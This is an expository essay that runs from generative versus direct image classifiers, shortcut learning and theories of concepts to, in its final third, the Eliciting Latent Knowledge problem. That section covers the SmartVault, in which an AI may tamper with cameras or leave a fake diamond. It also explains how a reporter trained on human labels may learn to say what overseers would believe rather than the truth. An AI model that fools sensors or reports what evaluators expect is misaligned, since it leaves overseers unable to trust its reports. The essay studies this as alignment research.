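The most useful comparison is between the Joint Energy Model and Wide ResNet, which have the same architecture. Adding the generative goal, along with a procedure that adjusts the input slightly before classifying it, raised the overall correlation from 0.27 to 0.43 without making the model worse on ordinary photographs. But on controversial images alone, the Joint Energy Model did not reliably beat the adversarially trained models, which have no generative goal. Much of its advantage there may come from robustness to adversarial images, which a direct model can also learn.

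In both experiments, the average judgement of the other participants predicted each person's judgements better than any model did. On ordinary images, the models that predicted best were direct. In an interview with Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute, the researchers concluded that human vision combines a rapid direct guess with generative computation. The ranking fits that conclusion, but the second experiment supports hybrids more than purely generative models, since the only purely generative model in it came last.

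Generative models can also fail to detect unfamiliar things. A model should give a low probability to an image unlike those it was trained on, but Golan and colleagues point out that deep generative models often give a high probability to unfamiliar images whose basic statistics, such as average brightness, are close to those of familiar ones. A plastic gem in familiar lighting might therefore get a high probability too.

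### Do generative classifiers avoid shortcuts?

A classifier may recognise a cow in a meadow but miss one on a beach, because the cows in its training images usually appeared with grass. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The classifier has learned a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what people mean by that label.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) gives a reason why direct models are prone to this. Once the grass is enough for the model to give "cow" a probability of 0.99, training corrects the score for "cow" in proportion to the remaining 0.01, which is a fiftieth of the correction at a probability of 0.5. So the model learns little more about horns and legs from the many cows on grass, and it may memorise the few cows on beaches. A generative model has to account for the whole image, so it must learn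 about the cow as well as the grass.

They tested this on five benchmarks, each with a set of hard cases where the shortcut fails or the data come from a new source. They trained all the models from scratch. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the percentage accuracy on the usual test cases, then on the hard ones. The fourth column gives the best result on the hard cases by any direct method, including some designed to prevent shortcuts.

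| Benchmark | Task | Ordinary direct training | Best direct, hard cases | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | 88.8 / 32.2 | 32.9 | 96.8 / 79.4 |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | 92.4 / 50.5 | 68.9 | 91.2 / 69.4 |
| Camelyon | Tissue slides from a new hospital | 95.2 / 78.3 | 78.3 | 98.3 / 90.8 |
| FMoW | Satellite images | 51.1 / 27.5 | 31.8 | 62.8 / 35.8 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | 90.6 / 53.3 | 58.1 | 79.8 / 61.4 |

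The generative classifiers always did best on the hard cases, by a wide margin on Waterbirds but by only half a point on CelebA. The image generators had many more parameters than the direct models, but making the direct models larger did not help much. On the usual cases, the generative method did worse on CelebA and almost 11 points worse on CivilComments. A larger generator also did worse than a small one on slides from the new hospital, probably because it had memorised too much of a limited training set.

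To find out when the method works, Li and colleagues tested classifiers on artificial data with one core feature, one shortcut that was right 90 per cent of the time, and 1,024 features of pure noise. When the core feature was very consistent, a simple generative classifier gave the shortcut almost no weight after as few as 16 examples, whereas logistic regression needed thousands. When the core feature was four times as variable, logistic regression did better on both kinds of case. It also did better when the noise features varied little, because it then had less to overfit.

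Li and colleagues conclude that generative classifiers favor the feature that predicts the label most consistently. This helps if that feature is the one people mean. But in a set of photographs without fakes, the look of a diamond predicts the label "diamond" perfectly, and what the stone is made of isn't visible. Nothing in those photographs would lead a generative classifier to treat the look as a shortcut.

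Recent tests of a large pretrained generator also found that it used many shortcuts. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compared Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP, a direct model that uses the same text encoder, on 20 kinds of object with changed backgrounds. When the new background had a conflicting texture, Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell from 91.4 to 72.4 per cent, and OpenCLIP's from 97.5 to 90.1. When the background was generated to suit the object's name, Stable Diffusion's accuracy rose to 97.0 per cent.

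Fathi and colleagues trace the problem to the scoring rule, which adds up the error over every pixel. Suppose an object covers 100 pixels of a 1,000-pixel image. Compared with the wrong label, the right label reduces the error by 5 on each of the object's pixels, or 500 in total. But it fits the background less well, adding 1 on each of the other 900 pixels, so the wrong label ends up with the lower total error by 400. An engineer could count only the object's pixels, but would first need a way to find the object.

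Differences in object size cause similar trouble. In scenes with one object much larger than the others, the models had to reject a caption that named one object wrongly. When the caption misnamed the large object and mentioned it first, Stable Diffusion was right 95.3 per cent of the time. When the caption misnamed a small object and mentioned the large one last, its accuracy fell to 58.5 per cent. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell less, from 99.7 to 76.8 per cent.

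Stable Diffusion mixed up the colours of naturally coloured fruit less often than OpenCLIP, though both did badly. Shown a strawberry and a banana, a model may choose the caption "a yellow strawberry" because something in the picture is yellow. OpenCLIP made this kind of error 86.7 per cent of the time and Stable Diffusion 64 per cent. With materials, Stable Diffusion did worse, choosing the right caption 7.9 per cent of the time against OpenCLIP's 25.9 per cent.

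These results don't contradict those of Li and colleagues, who compared generative and direct models trained on the same small datasets. Fathi and colleagues compared two models already trained on very large collections of captioned images. Generative training seems to protect well against shortcuts when data are limited and an irrelevant feature is strongly correlated with the label. A direct model trained on images of objects against enough different backgrounds may not need that protection.

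### What scale gives direct models, and what generation costs

Direct models have improved a great deal just from being made larger and trained on more images. The best version of ViT-22B, trained on about 4 billion images, was right 84 per cent of the time on the 17 sets of altered images in the 2023 comparison, compared with 71 per cent for Imagen. Size and data also seem to reduce the preference for texture. A smaller classifier of the same family, trained on 14 million images, had a shape bias of 42 per cent, while ViT-22B's was 87 per cent.

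Li and colleagues trained a direct model on 1.2 million labelled photographs before the CelebA task. It improved but still didn't match the generative classifier's pattern of results on the hard cases. However, 1.2 million images is few by current standards, so this result is weak evidence of what training on billions would do.

The generative method also takes far more computation. For each image in their two-label tasks, Li and colleagues ran the network with 100 samples of noise per label. Fathi and colleagues used 50 noise levels per label. Even at 50 runs per label, choosing among 1,000 labels would take 50,000 runs, whereas a direct classifier needs one. Li and colleagues call the amount of computation impractically high, and Jaini and colleagues say that their approach "does not yield a practical classifier".

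### Video generators that recognise in a single pass

By 2026, the most successful way to recognise things with a generator was to train a classifier on its internal activity. In *Gen4U* (King, Mahendran and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind took Veo 3, a video generator, and left its weights unchanged. They added a fixed amount of noise to a video, ran the network once with an uninformative caption, and recorded the activity in one of its later layers. A small classifier trained on labelled videos then used this activity to name the action. This gave the best results so far on Something-Something V2, a demanding test of action recognition.

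Earlier studies had found that video generators represent depth and camera position well but categories poorly. King and colleagues found that this weakness shrinks as the generators improve. In Veo 3, category information was easiest to read at about 60 per cent noise and about 70 per cent of the way through the network. It became harder to read in the last layers, probably because the network was turning its description back into pixels.

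Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners*, went further and retrained a video generator to answer in one pass. Their system, GenCeption, takes a video and a written instruction for a task, such as estimating depth or marking the object a phrase describes. It matched or beat specialised models on many of these tasks, sometimes with a small fraction of their training data. With the same retraining data, it also beat networks that had first learned to fill in missing parts of videos. Its training videos were mostly synthetic and showed people, but it could also handle real footage, animals and robots. Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues (2025), in *From Generation to Generalization*, had already adapted video generators to new visual tasks with a handful of examples.

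These systems learn by generating and then recognise directly. This is close to amortised inference, although nobody trains them to reproduce the answers of a search. Peters and colleagues describe purely direct and purely generative models as opposite corners of a large space, and the best machines of 2026 are somewhere in between. King and colleagues and Wang and colleagues mainly measured accuracy, so it is unclear from their work whether these systems make the same mistakes as people.

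Direct readouts from video generators may also have lost the protection against shortcuts. On CivilComments, Li and colleagues trained a text model to predict both the words of a comment and the label that followed. It was right on 35.4 per cent of the hard cases, no better than the 35.7 per cent of a similar model that learned only to predict the label. A model that started from the label and predicted the words reached 61.4 per cent. The benefit came from scoring each label by how well it accounted for the text, rather than from learning to generate text alone. A direct readout from a video generator skips that scoring.

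## Is having a concept more than being able to recognise its instances?

Most comparisons of people and machines count how often an answer matches a picture's assigned label. This measures how well a system sorts pictures, which it can do without having the concept that the label expresses. After long training, some pigeons can detect cancerous tissue in X-rays about as well as human pathologists, according to *Varieties of Natural Concepts* (Hampton, 2024). The pigeons presumably don't know that cancer is a disease, or that a person can have it before it shows on an X-ray. Similarly, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, English speakers can hear a clear difference between the sounds "r" and "l" without having any idea of those sounds that they could use in deliberate thinking. Conversely, most people have the concept of cancer but can't read an X-ray.

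### The core of a concept and the procedure for identifying instances

For a long time, the usual theory was that a concept is a definition. On this theory, having the concept of a bachelor means knowing that bachelors are unmarried men. In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis developed an alternative, the prototype theory, in which a concept is a set of features that members tend to have, and something belongs if it has enough of them.

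Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, illustrate this with six features of birds, such as flying and singing. An animal gains a point for each feature it has and loses a point for each one it lacks. A robin has all six and scores 6, an imaginary bird called Tweetie has four and scores 2, and a chicken has one and scores −4. If the mind checks features until the total passes a threshold, it will accept a robin sooner than an ostrich. People do respond faster to typical examples, but a chicken is still a bird despite its low score.

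Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, tested whether such effects show that a concept is a prototype. Along with categories such as fruit and vehicle, they used clearly defined ones, including even numbers. People rated 8 as a better example of an even number than 34, and they were faster to confirm that better examples belonged to their category. In a third experiment, new participants said that being an even number is not a matter of degree, but still rated some even numbers as better examples than others. So neither graded ratings nor faster answers can show that a concept has no definition.

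Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith proposed in 1981 that a concept has a core, which determines what belongs to it, and an identification procedure, which lets people recognise instances quickly. For "grandmother", the identification procedure uses grey hair, glasses and perhaps a plate of biscuits, while the core is being the mother of a parent. As Laurence and Margolis point out, Tina Turner was a grandmother without looking like the stereotype, and a kind old woman who bakes may have no children.

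Smith and Medin (1981), in *The Classical View*, suggest that a concept's identification procedure uses mainly perceptible features, whereas its core may contain more abstract ones. For example, a cup usually has a handle, but it may be a cup because it can hold a drink. For clothing, the core might be that someone intended a person to wear it. No single shape or texture corresponds to that intention, so the identification procedure needs a long list of alternatives, such as sleeves, laces or a brim.

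Osherson and Smith also showed that degrees of resemblance combine badly. One proposed rule, from a branch of mathematics called fuzzy set theory, was that a thing's degree of membership in a combined category is the lower of its degrees of membership in the two parts. Suppose a striped apple counts as striped to degree 0.8 and as an apple to degree 0.3, because apples seldom have stripes. Under this rule it is a striped apple only to degree 0.3, though it is an excellent example of one. It is also "not an apple" to degree 0.7, so the rule makes it an apple that is not an apple to degree 0.3, when the answer should be zero. Other rules for combining prototypes avoid this result, but the example shows that it is odd to treat resemblance to typical apples as the degree to which something is an apple.

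One problem with the two-part theory is that hardly anyone can say what the core of most concepts is. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein made this point with games. Some have no winner, some have only one player, and some, such as professional football, may not amuse their players. Smith and Medin reply that this shows only that nobody has found a definition yet, perhaps because people have looked for perceptible features. That is a fair reply, but people can also share a concept while being badly wrong about the thing. Two doctors who disagree about the symptoms of measles are still disagreeing about measles, and people with mistaken beliefs about smallpox still had the concept of it.

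Even without a theory of cores, we have good reason to separate what a concept covers from how people recognise its instances. Laurence and Margolis imagine a nervous traveller, Jane, who sees a vine on the path and thinks it is a snake. If "snake" covered whatever Jane's recognition procedure accepted, the vine would be a snake and she would have made no mistake.

### An altered raccoon and a sponge that looks like a rock

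Frank Keil's 1989 studies tested whether children make this separation. In one story, which JoVE retells in a guide to the method, a raccoon is gradually changed until it is black with a white stripe and has implanted glands that make it smell like a skunk. The child then says whether it is a raccoon or a skunk. In a matching story about an artefact, someone turns a tyre into a shoe.

Kindergarten children mostly said the raccoon had become a skunk. By age nine or ten, most said it was still a raccoon. Children of all these ages tended to accept that the tyre had become a shoe, so the older ones weren't rejecting every change of category.

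Adults also treat artefacts and animals differently. In an experiment that Hampton describes, people judged a building whose features changed step by step from those of a church to those of an art gallery. As people became less likely to call it a church, they became more likely, by about the same amount, to call it a gallery. But when an imaginary animal mixed the features of two species, people were reluctant to put it in either.

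These findings are a main source of support for psychological essentialism, which Ahn, Kalish and colleagues describe in *Why essences are essential in the psychology of concepts* as the view that people act as if things in a category share some essential property. This is a claim about what people believe, so it could be true even if biology had found no such property. The raccoon story doesn't show exactly what older children believe, because it also tells them that the animal started life as a raccoon. They may be going by its history rather than by anything inside it. Either way, a photograph of the finished animal would not contain the information they use.

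A second set of studies asked children about appearance and reality. In 1983, John Flavell and colleagues showed preschool children a sponge that looked like a rock, let them squeeze it, and asked what it looked like and what it "really and truly" was. Most children between four and five said it looked like a rock but was a sponge. Most three-year-olds said it was a sponge and also looked like one. *Development of Knowledge About the Appearance-Reality Distinction* (Flavell, Green and Flavell, 1986) reported seven further studies, in which many three-year-olds failed even simple versions of the task and did not improve with teaching. Chinese children of the same ages made similar errors, according to the abstract of a 1983 comparison on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page.

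Three-year-olds can make their mistake in either direction. If an adult puts a glass of milk behind a red filter, the children insist that it looks like milk. If the adult asks about the colour instead, they tend to say that the milk really is red.

Critics argue that the questions confuse children, because in ordinary speech "it looks like a rock" often means that it probably is one. In the first study in *Three-Year-Olds Understand Appearance and Reality* (Moll and Tomasello, 2011), 24 three-year-olds saw pairs such as a chocolate bar and an eraser that looked like one, and learned what each was for. They chose correctly 69 per cent of the time when an adult asked for "the real, true chocolate", and 62 per cent of the time when the adult asked for the thing that "only looks like chocolate". Both results are modest, but better than guessing.

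In the second study, the adult held up the chocolate-like eraser, and 24 other children had to point to either a chocolate bar or an ordinary eraser. They pointed to the item it resembled 64 per cent of the time when asked what the object looked like, and 66 per cent of the time when asked what it really was. Moll and Tomasello conclude that three-year-olds can tell a real thing from an imitation, but can't yet hold in mind that one object looks like one thing and is another. But three-year-olds readily accept that a single object is both a crayon and an eraser, which suggests that the difficulty isn't only in applying two descriptions to one object.

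The ability to distinguish appearance from reality matters outside the laboratory because children learn much of what they know about hidden facts from other people. In *More than Meets the Eye*, Lane et al. (2014) showed three- to six-year-olds familiar objects, such as a rock, and then told them that each was something else, such as soap. Children who firmly grasped the distinction accepted these claims more readily. So did children whose informant mentioned that the object was not what it looked like. A child who accepts the claim puts the object in a different category even though it looks the same as before.

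### Can a word depend on facts that its users cannot detect?

In the sponge task, a squeeze is enough to discover the truth. But the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that a word's extension, the set of things it covers, can depend on facts that none of its users could discover at the time. *The meaning of 'meaning'* (Putnam, 1975) offered a counterexample to the assumption, shared by many philosophers, that a speaker's psychological state fixes the extension of the speaker's words.

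Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is not H₂O but has a different chemical formula, which he abbreviates to XYZ. It looks and tastes like water, it quenches thirst, and the people there call it "water". In 1750, nobody on either planet knows enough chemistry to tell the liquids apart. A person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth therefore have the same beliefs about what they drink, and they recognise it in the same way. Yet in Putnam's view the word covers H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. If he is right, the psychological state they share cannot be enough to fix the word's extension.

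Putnam argues that people use a word like "water" for whatever is the same kind of liquid as the samples around them. Those samples determine which kind that is, though chemists may take centuries to identify it. An Earth traveller in 1750 who called a glass of XYZ "water" would have been wrong, even though no one alive then could have shown it.

Some philosophers object that the two people in Putnam's example can't be identical, since human bodies are mostly water. They are right, but the argument would work equally well with diamonds, which bodies don't contain. The more important question is whether the traveller would be wrong. Putnam relies on readers to agree that XYZ is not water, and those who disagree have no reason to accept his conclusion.

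In an earlier paper, *Meaning and Reference* (1973), Putnam described a "division of linguistic labor", in which a person can know the meaning of a term without being able to recognise what it covers, because others in the community can. In his best-known example, Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still covered only elms. Similarly, the guard at the vault's monitor can mean by "diamond" what a gemmologist would confirm, even if the guard cannot carry out the test. This part of Putnam's view is easier to accept than the Twin Earth example, because it needs only experts who exist and whose judgement ordinary speakers would accept.

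### Similarity, use and the evidence against strict essentialism

Applied to ordinary speakers, Putnam's view implies that they call a liquid "water" when they believe that it is H₂O. *Water Is Not H2O* (Malt, 1994) tested this in four experiments with 159 students and found that neither the presence nor the amount of H₂O explained well which liquids people call "water". On average, the students estimated that tea is about 91 per cent H₂O and salt water about 83 per cent, yet people call salt water a kind of water and not tea. Where a liquid comes from and what people do with it seem to matter too.

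The tea example is not decisive, because someone may think that a cup of tea is nearly all water and still call it "tea", the more useful word. Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, avoided this difficulty by asking people about the Twin Earth liquid itself. Across four studies, people agreed with Putnam only in part. They used two criteria, one based on a liquid's surface features and one on its deeper causal properties, so they judged the liquid to be water in one sense but not in another.

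Braisby, Franks and Hampton (1996), in *Essentialism, word use, and concepts*, had already complained that the studies supporting essentialism covered too few situations. If people discovered that a single cat was a robot, they might well say that it isn't a cat. But if they discovered that all cats were robots, they might prefer to keep calling them cats, in which case being an animal was never essential to the meaning of the word.

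An essentialist can reply that these results concern naming, while essentialism concerns what people believe about the world. People could believe that water has a hidden nature and still name liquids by their uses. With this reply, the essentialist keeps essentialism as a theory of belief but gives up the idea that an essence alone determines when people will apply a word.

Hampton defends the rival view that similarity decides most cases. On this view, something belongs in a category if it has enough of the prototype's features, weighted by importance. These can include features that aren't visible, such as an object's function. For many words, there is also no hidden fact that determines what they apply to. Nothing about Pluto had changed when astronomers voted in 2006 to reclassify it as a dwarf planet, which changed what "planet" covers in astronomy.

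Even so, Hampton does not think similarity decides everything. People rate whales as fairly typical of fish but are less willing to say that they are fish. Seahorses are rated as less typical, but people are more willing to say that they are fish. People defer to biology when deciding what is a fish and go by resemblance when deciding what is typical. Hampton concludes that some concepts depend on the physical world, some on how a community uses a word, and some only on one person's habits of thought. Putnam's argument fits the first group best, and Hampton thinks few everyday words belong to that group.

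People do not always use everyday categories consistently. In one of Hampton's studies, 54 per cent of people agreed that a lift is a vehicle, but 82 per cent of another group agreed that it is a machine that is also a vehicle. In another study, half the participants said that a mushroom is either a fruit or a vegetable, though only 10 per cent called it a vegetable and nobody called it a fruit. In such cases, it may be impossible to say whether a system has applied the word faithfully, because people have not settled what they mean by it.

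### What this means for the two accounts of vision

Direct recognition and analysis by synthesis can both be used to identify instances of a concept. A network can learn that grey hair and glasses go with the label "grandmother", and a generative model can infer an elderly face from the same photograph. Neither method can establish from the photograph whether the woman's children have children. Better recognition would not help, because the evidence is in a birth register.

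The altered raccoon also shows what is wrong with measuring success by agreement with a label. If the person labelling the photographs sees only the finished animal, they will label it "skunk", and any other answer from a model will be marked wrong.

A generative model can include an altered raccoon among its possible scenes, just as it can include a fake diamond, so it can use a veterinary record if one is available.

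Even a complete and correct description of a scene leaves open which word applies. For example, a chemist would call a factory-made stone of pure crystalline carbon a diamond, but a buyer who uses the word only for mined stones would not.

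## Why might a system that simulates the world predict the observer instead?

Suppose an AI system simulates a vault in full detail, including the swap of its diamond for a glass fake. A chemist and a buyer may disagree about whether a factory-made diamond counts as a diamond, but both would say that glass doesn't. The system still needs a component that turns the simulated state into the answer "no, that isn't a diamond". Engineers usually have to train this component on answers that people have given, so it may learn what people would say about the vault instead of what is in it.

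### The SmartVault: a predictor and a reporter

Christiano and colleagues explain the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, whose owner wants to keep a diamond safe. The vault has a camera and many devices for stopping robbers. The devices are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. Its main part is a predictor, which takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge some of the predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict their judgements. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted video looks best.

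This works as long as the video shows what is really happening. But some sequences of actions would put a fake on the pedestal or tamper with the camera, and their videos would look good too. If fooling the camera is easier than stopping a skilled robber, the search will tend to find a way to fool the camera.

The predictor seems to have the missing information. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a robber has taken it, the predictor has to represent, in some form, what happened to the camera. Engineers could add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on cases that people can judge with confidence, such as those where a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. They would then ask it about plans that nobody can understand.

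Two very different reporters could do equally well in this training. The first is the direct translator, which translates what the predictor represents about the diamond into human terms. Suppose the predictor has a variable for what is at each position in space, while people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The direct translator finds the position that contains the diamond and checks which of those places it is in.

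The second is the human simulator. It uses only the predicted video and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would conclude. When a weak AI operates the vault, that conclusion is correct, so the two reporters give the same answers. When a stronger AI swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

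### Two maps between models of the world

In Christiano's formal version of the problem, the human's model has three parts. S is the set of possible histories of the world as people describe them, P gives the prior probability of each history, and O(s) is the video that history s would produce. The AI's model has corresponding parts S′, P′ and O′. The histories in S′ may look nothing like those in S, but both models produce the same kind of video.

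The direct translator uses a map c from S′ to S, which takes a history in the AI's terms to a history of the same events in human terms. The human simulator uses an indirect map instead:

c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

To apply c*, the system takes a history s′ from its own simulation and renders the video it would produce, O′(s′). It then finds the human histories that would also produce this video and weights them by the human's prior. This second step is analysis by synthesis with the human's model. Because c* uses the simulation only to produce a video, even a system that simulates the vault in every detail would identify the diamond by its picture, as the guard does.

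Suppose the owner starts with a probability of 0.95 that the diamond is present and 0.05 that it has been stolen. If it has been stolen, the owner thinks the probability that the thief left a fake that looks perfect on video is 0.001. If it is present, the video is certain to show it. When the video shows a diamond, the odds that the real one is present are therefore 0.95 to 0.05 × 0.001, or 19,000 to 1, a probability of about 0.99995.

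The AI has worked out what the plan will do, and assigns a probability of 0.98 to the diamond being stolen and replaced with a perfect fake. The video will appear to show a diamond either way, so it doesn't change this probability.

| History in the AI's simulation | AI's probability | Probability that the diamond is present, using c | Using c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on the pedestal | 0.02 | 1 | 0.99995 |
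| A thief leaves a perfect fake | 0.98 | 0 | 0.99995 |
| Average of the two | | 0.02 | 0.99995 |

The owner reasoned correctly, since 0.99995 is the right answer given the owner's model and the video. A human simulator that reasons perfectly with that model will give the same answer, so removing careless errors doesn't solve the problem.

The map c is harder to define than c*. Christiano and colleagues say that they cannot precisely specify what it should do, or even show that it must exist, so they concentrate on cases where the right translation is clear. One is the Game of Life, a grid of live or dead cells that changes by three fixed rules. In their version, the AI represents every cell, while people see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. People think in terms of objects, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally. The direct translator searches the grid for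 the pattern of cells that forms the object. The human simulator counts the live cells in each block and infers which objects a person would conclude are there from those counts.

### What one wrong label in a hundred does

Suppose the owner labels 10,000 training cases and gets 100 of them wrong because a trick in the video fooled him. The human simulator assigns a probability of 0.99 to the label the owner would choose, and the direct translator assigns 0.99 to the true label. They do equally well on the 9,900 cases the owner labelled correctly. On each of the other 100, the human simulator assigns the owner's label a probability of 0.99, while the direct translator assigns it 0.01.

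The usual loss function is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the label. Measured in bits, the direct translator's loss is higher by log₂(0.99/0.01), or about 6.6, on each wrong label, and by about 660 in total. With a million labels and the same error rate, the total would be about 66,000 bits. More data of the same quality therefore favors the human simulator more strongly.

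This happens only if the errors are predictable. If the owner had pressed the wrong key at random in 1 per cent of cases, neither reporter could predict which ones, so neither would gain an advantage. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They consider an agent that does as well as possible on its training objective, however its circumstances change. If the evaluator's mistakes in training are learnable, every such agent will report what the evaluator would believe.

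Even when a person's answer contains no mistakes, rewarding a reporter for matching it exactly favours the human simulator, which can predict that person's choice of words. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when a person would judge it unambiguously worse than an alternative, training AI critics to point out how a label might be wrong, and rechecking the few labels that most affect the reporter's behaviour. If 10,000 labels are enough for training, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be tolerable. They think these measures could probably make errors rare enough, and that the harder problem arises when every label is correct.

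Friedl and colleagues describe an AI that learns from a human engineer's labels to predict whether code is correct. Even if all the labels are right, the AI may learn to predict the engineer's opinion instead of correctness, because both match the labels. The two differ on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method doesn't favor some fully capable agents over others, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator, as long as the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside the training data.

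The theorem doesn't show how likely this is. It assumes that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the problem can arise even when there is nothing to translate. Engineers can rule out the human simulator only with data on which it fails or with a training method that favors the direct translator for some other reason.

### Better observations and better evaluators

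More cameras would make the vault harder to fool. They would also complicate the human simulator's task, because it has to work out every reading and what a person would conclude from them all. If AI assistants kept inventing better sensors, the direct translator might eventually become the simpler of the two. But the owner may not understand how such a sensor works and would have to ask an AI what its readings mean, which brings back the original problem. The assistants might also run out of ideas and only build smaller and smaller cameras. Christiano and colleagues add that it would be dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system.

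Another proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool a second person who is watching, and then label the result. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9, while the observer checks only 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that predicts the observer's answer will be wrong. However, a better human simulator could check all 100 and match the operator's labels every time. That simulator would still miss an attack that depends on physics no person knows.

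AI assistants could teach people the missing physics. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that such assistants are honest and competent, but warn that the SmartVault's predictor might still learn things faster than any assistant could explain them. Training a network to predict how proteins fold, for example, may take much less computation than training one that can explain why a protein folds as it does. The owner could instead adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, but that model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond".

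A related idea is to train on a series of increasingly careful evaluators, H(1) to H(N), and hope that the reporter extrapolates to the truth. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reviews proposals for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), objects that the reporter might instead learn H(M) for some M larger than N, an evaluator better than any in the training data but still possible to fool. Labelling each answer with its evaluator's number doesn't solve this, since the reporter may learn how the engineers produced the data and behave unpredictably when given a number they never used. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) similarly trains language models on a range of oversight levels, then asks for answers that meet an ideal evaluator's standard.

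### Is the direct translator simpler?

Even if both reporters fit the data, training might find the simpler one. The human simulator needs a description of how people think the whole world works and a way to draw inferences from it. The direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. A penalty on complexity therefore seems to favour the direct translator, especially if the reporter has to answer only one kind of question.

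But the length of those definitions depends on the predictor. Suppose the human's model and its method of inference take 50 million bits to describe, however large the predictor is. With a small predictor, c might take 5 million bits, and the penalty would select the direct translator. With a larger predictor that describes the vault in less familiar terms, c might take 500 million bits, and the same penalty would select the human simulator. In the Game of Life, the direct translator has to store the whole pattern of cells for each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells, while a description of how the objects move and collide can grow more slowly.

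The human simulator may also need less description, because a predictor that has to anticipate what guards and robbers will do already models people, and a reporter could reuse that model. Christiano raised this concern in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* and tried to address it in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. People answer the training questions correctly, so an honest answerer contains information about what people will say. If training used that information to narrow down the model of the human, the rest of that model would take less to specify, which could offset the honest answerer's extra complexity. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, by a researcher who worked on the idea with Christiano, describes numerous problems with it and ways to patch some of them.

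A different penalty relies on the fact that a direct translator works with only one predictor. If engineers rearranged the predictor's internal variables, the direct translator would produce nonsense, while the human simulator would still work as long as it could find the video. Christiano and colleagues consider penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. A human simulator can avoid this penalty by memorising what the real predictor looks like and answering nonsense if a spot check finds anything different. Memorising the predictor takes few bits if it is simple to describe, as a model of the Game of Life could be, even with an enormous grid.

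### Is it faster?

The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so the direct translator can in principle look up the answer, while the human simulator has to work through the human's model for each question. Penalizing the computation a reporter uses might therefore favor the direct translator.

If the predictor has 10¹³ variables, however, even looking up an answer may mean consulting many of them. Inference in the human's model could then take less computation, unless the training cases make it hard. Some inferences are practically impossible, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, but such a case might also be too hard for the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues consider this proposal more promising than a simple penalty on complexity, because they cannot rule out a set of training cases that are hard for a human simulator and easy for a direct translator.

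"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers counting the computation that the predictor does before the reporter can answer. A predictor that simulates events in order will represent the theft before it represents the last frame of the video. The direct translator can answer as soon as the theft occurs in the simulation, while the human simulator seems to have to wait for the rest of the video in case it contains a clue.

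But suppose a robber first tampers with the camera so that it will show the diamond whatever happens, and only then decides whether to steal it. Once the camera is compromised, the owner is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it isn't yet certain whether the robber will take it, so the human simulator can answer first. The penalty would favour a reporter that stops as soon as it has established either that the diamond is safe or that the owner will think so.

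### Looking for suspicious patterns across many answers

Many cases together might expose a reporter that seems reasonable in each one. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops the theft. The vault's actions include one that looks harmless, such as reading the same part of a computer's memory over and over. The AI has learned that this corrupts the camera, and assigns a probability of 49 per cent to successful tampering. The owner, who sees no significance in the action, assigns 1 per cent. Both assign 1 per cent to the vault actually stopping the robber.

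The AI therefore expects the diamond to look safe about half the time. The human simulator has to explain those videos with the owner's model, in which tampering and a successful defence are equally likely. So it reports tampering in about 25 per cent of cases and a safe diamond in about 25 per cent, but almost never both. If the two were independent, they would occur together in about 6 per cent of cases. The direct translator reports tampering in 49 per cent of cases and a safe diamond in 1 per cent, and the two reports are not negatively correlated in this way. An examiner could penalise a reporter that treats the two as alternatives without reason.

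A more elaborate human simulator could look for the patterns that an examiner would notice and adjust its answers to hide them. It would have to identify where the owner's expectations are wrong, which might require running the whole predictor many times. But a smaller model, only somewhat better than the owner's, might find these errors with little computation. Christiano and colleagues think it quite possible that the direct translator would still be much faster under some consistency test.

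### Continuity and the random seed

After publishing the problem, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, although it found a counterexample to every main type of proposal. The 32 main prizes went to proposals that overcame the counterexamples already listed, and another 24 received honourable mentions of $1,000 each.

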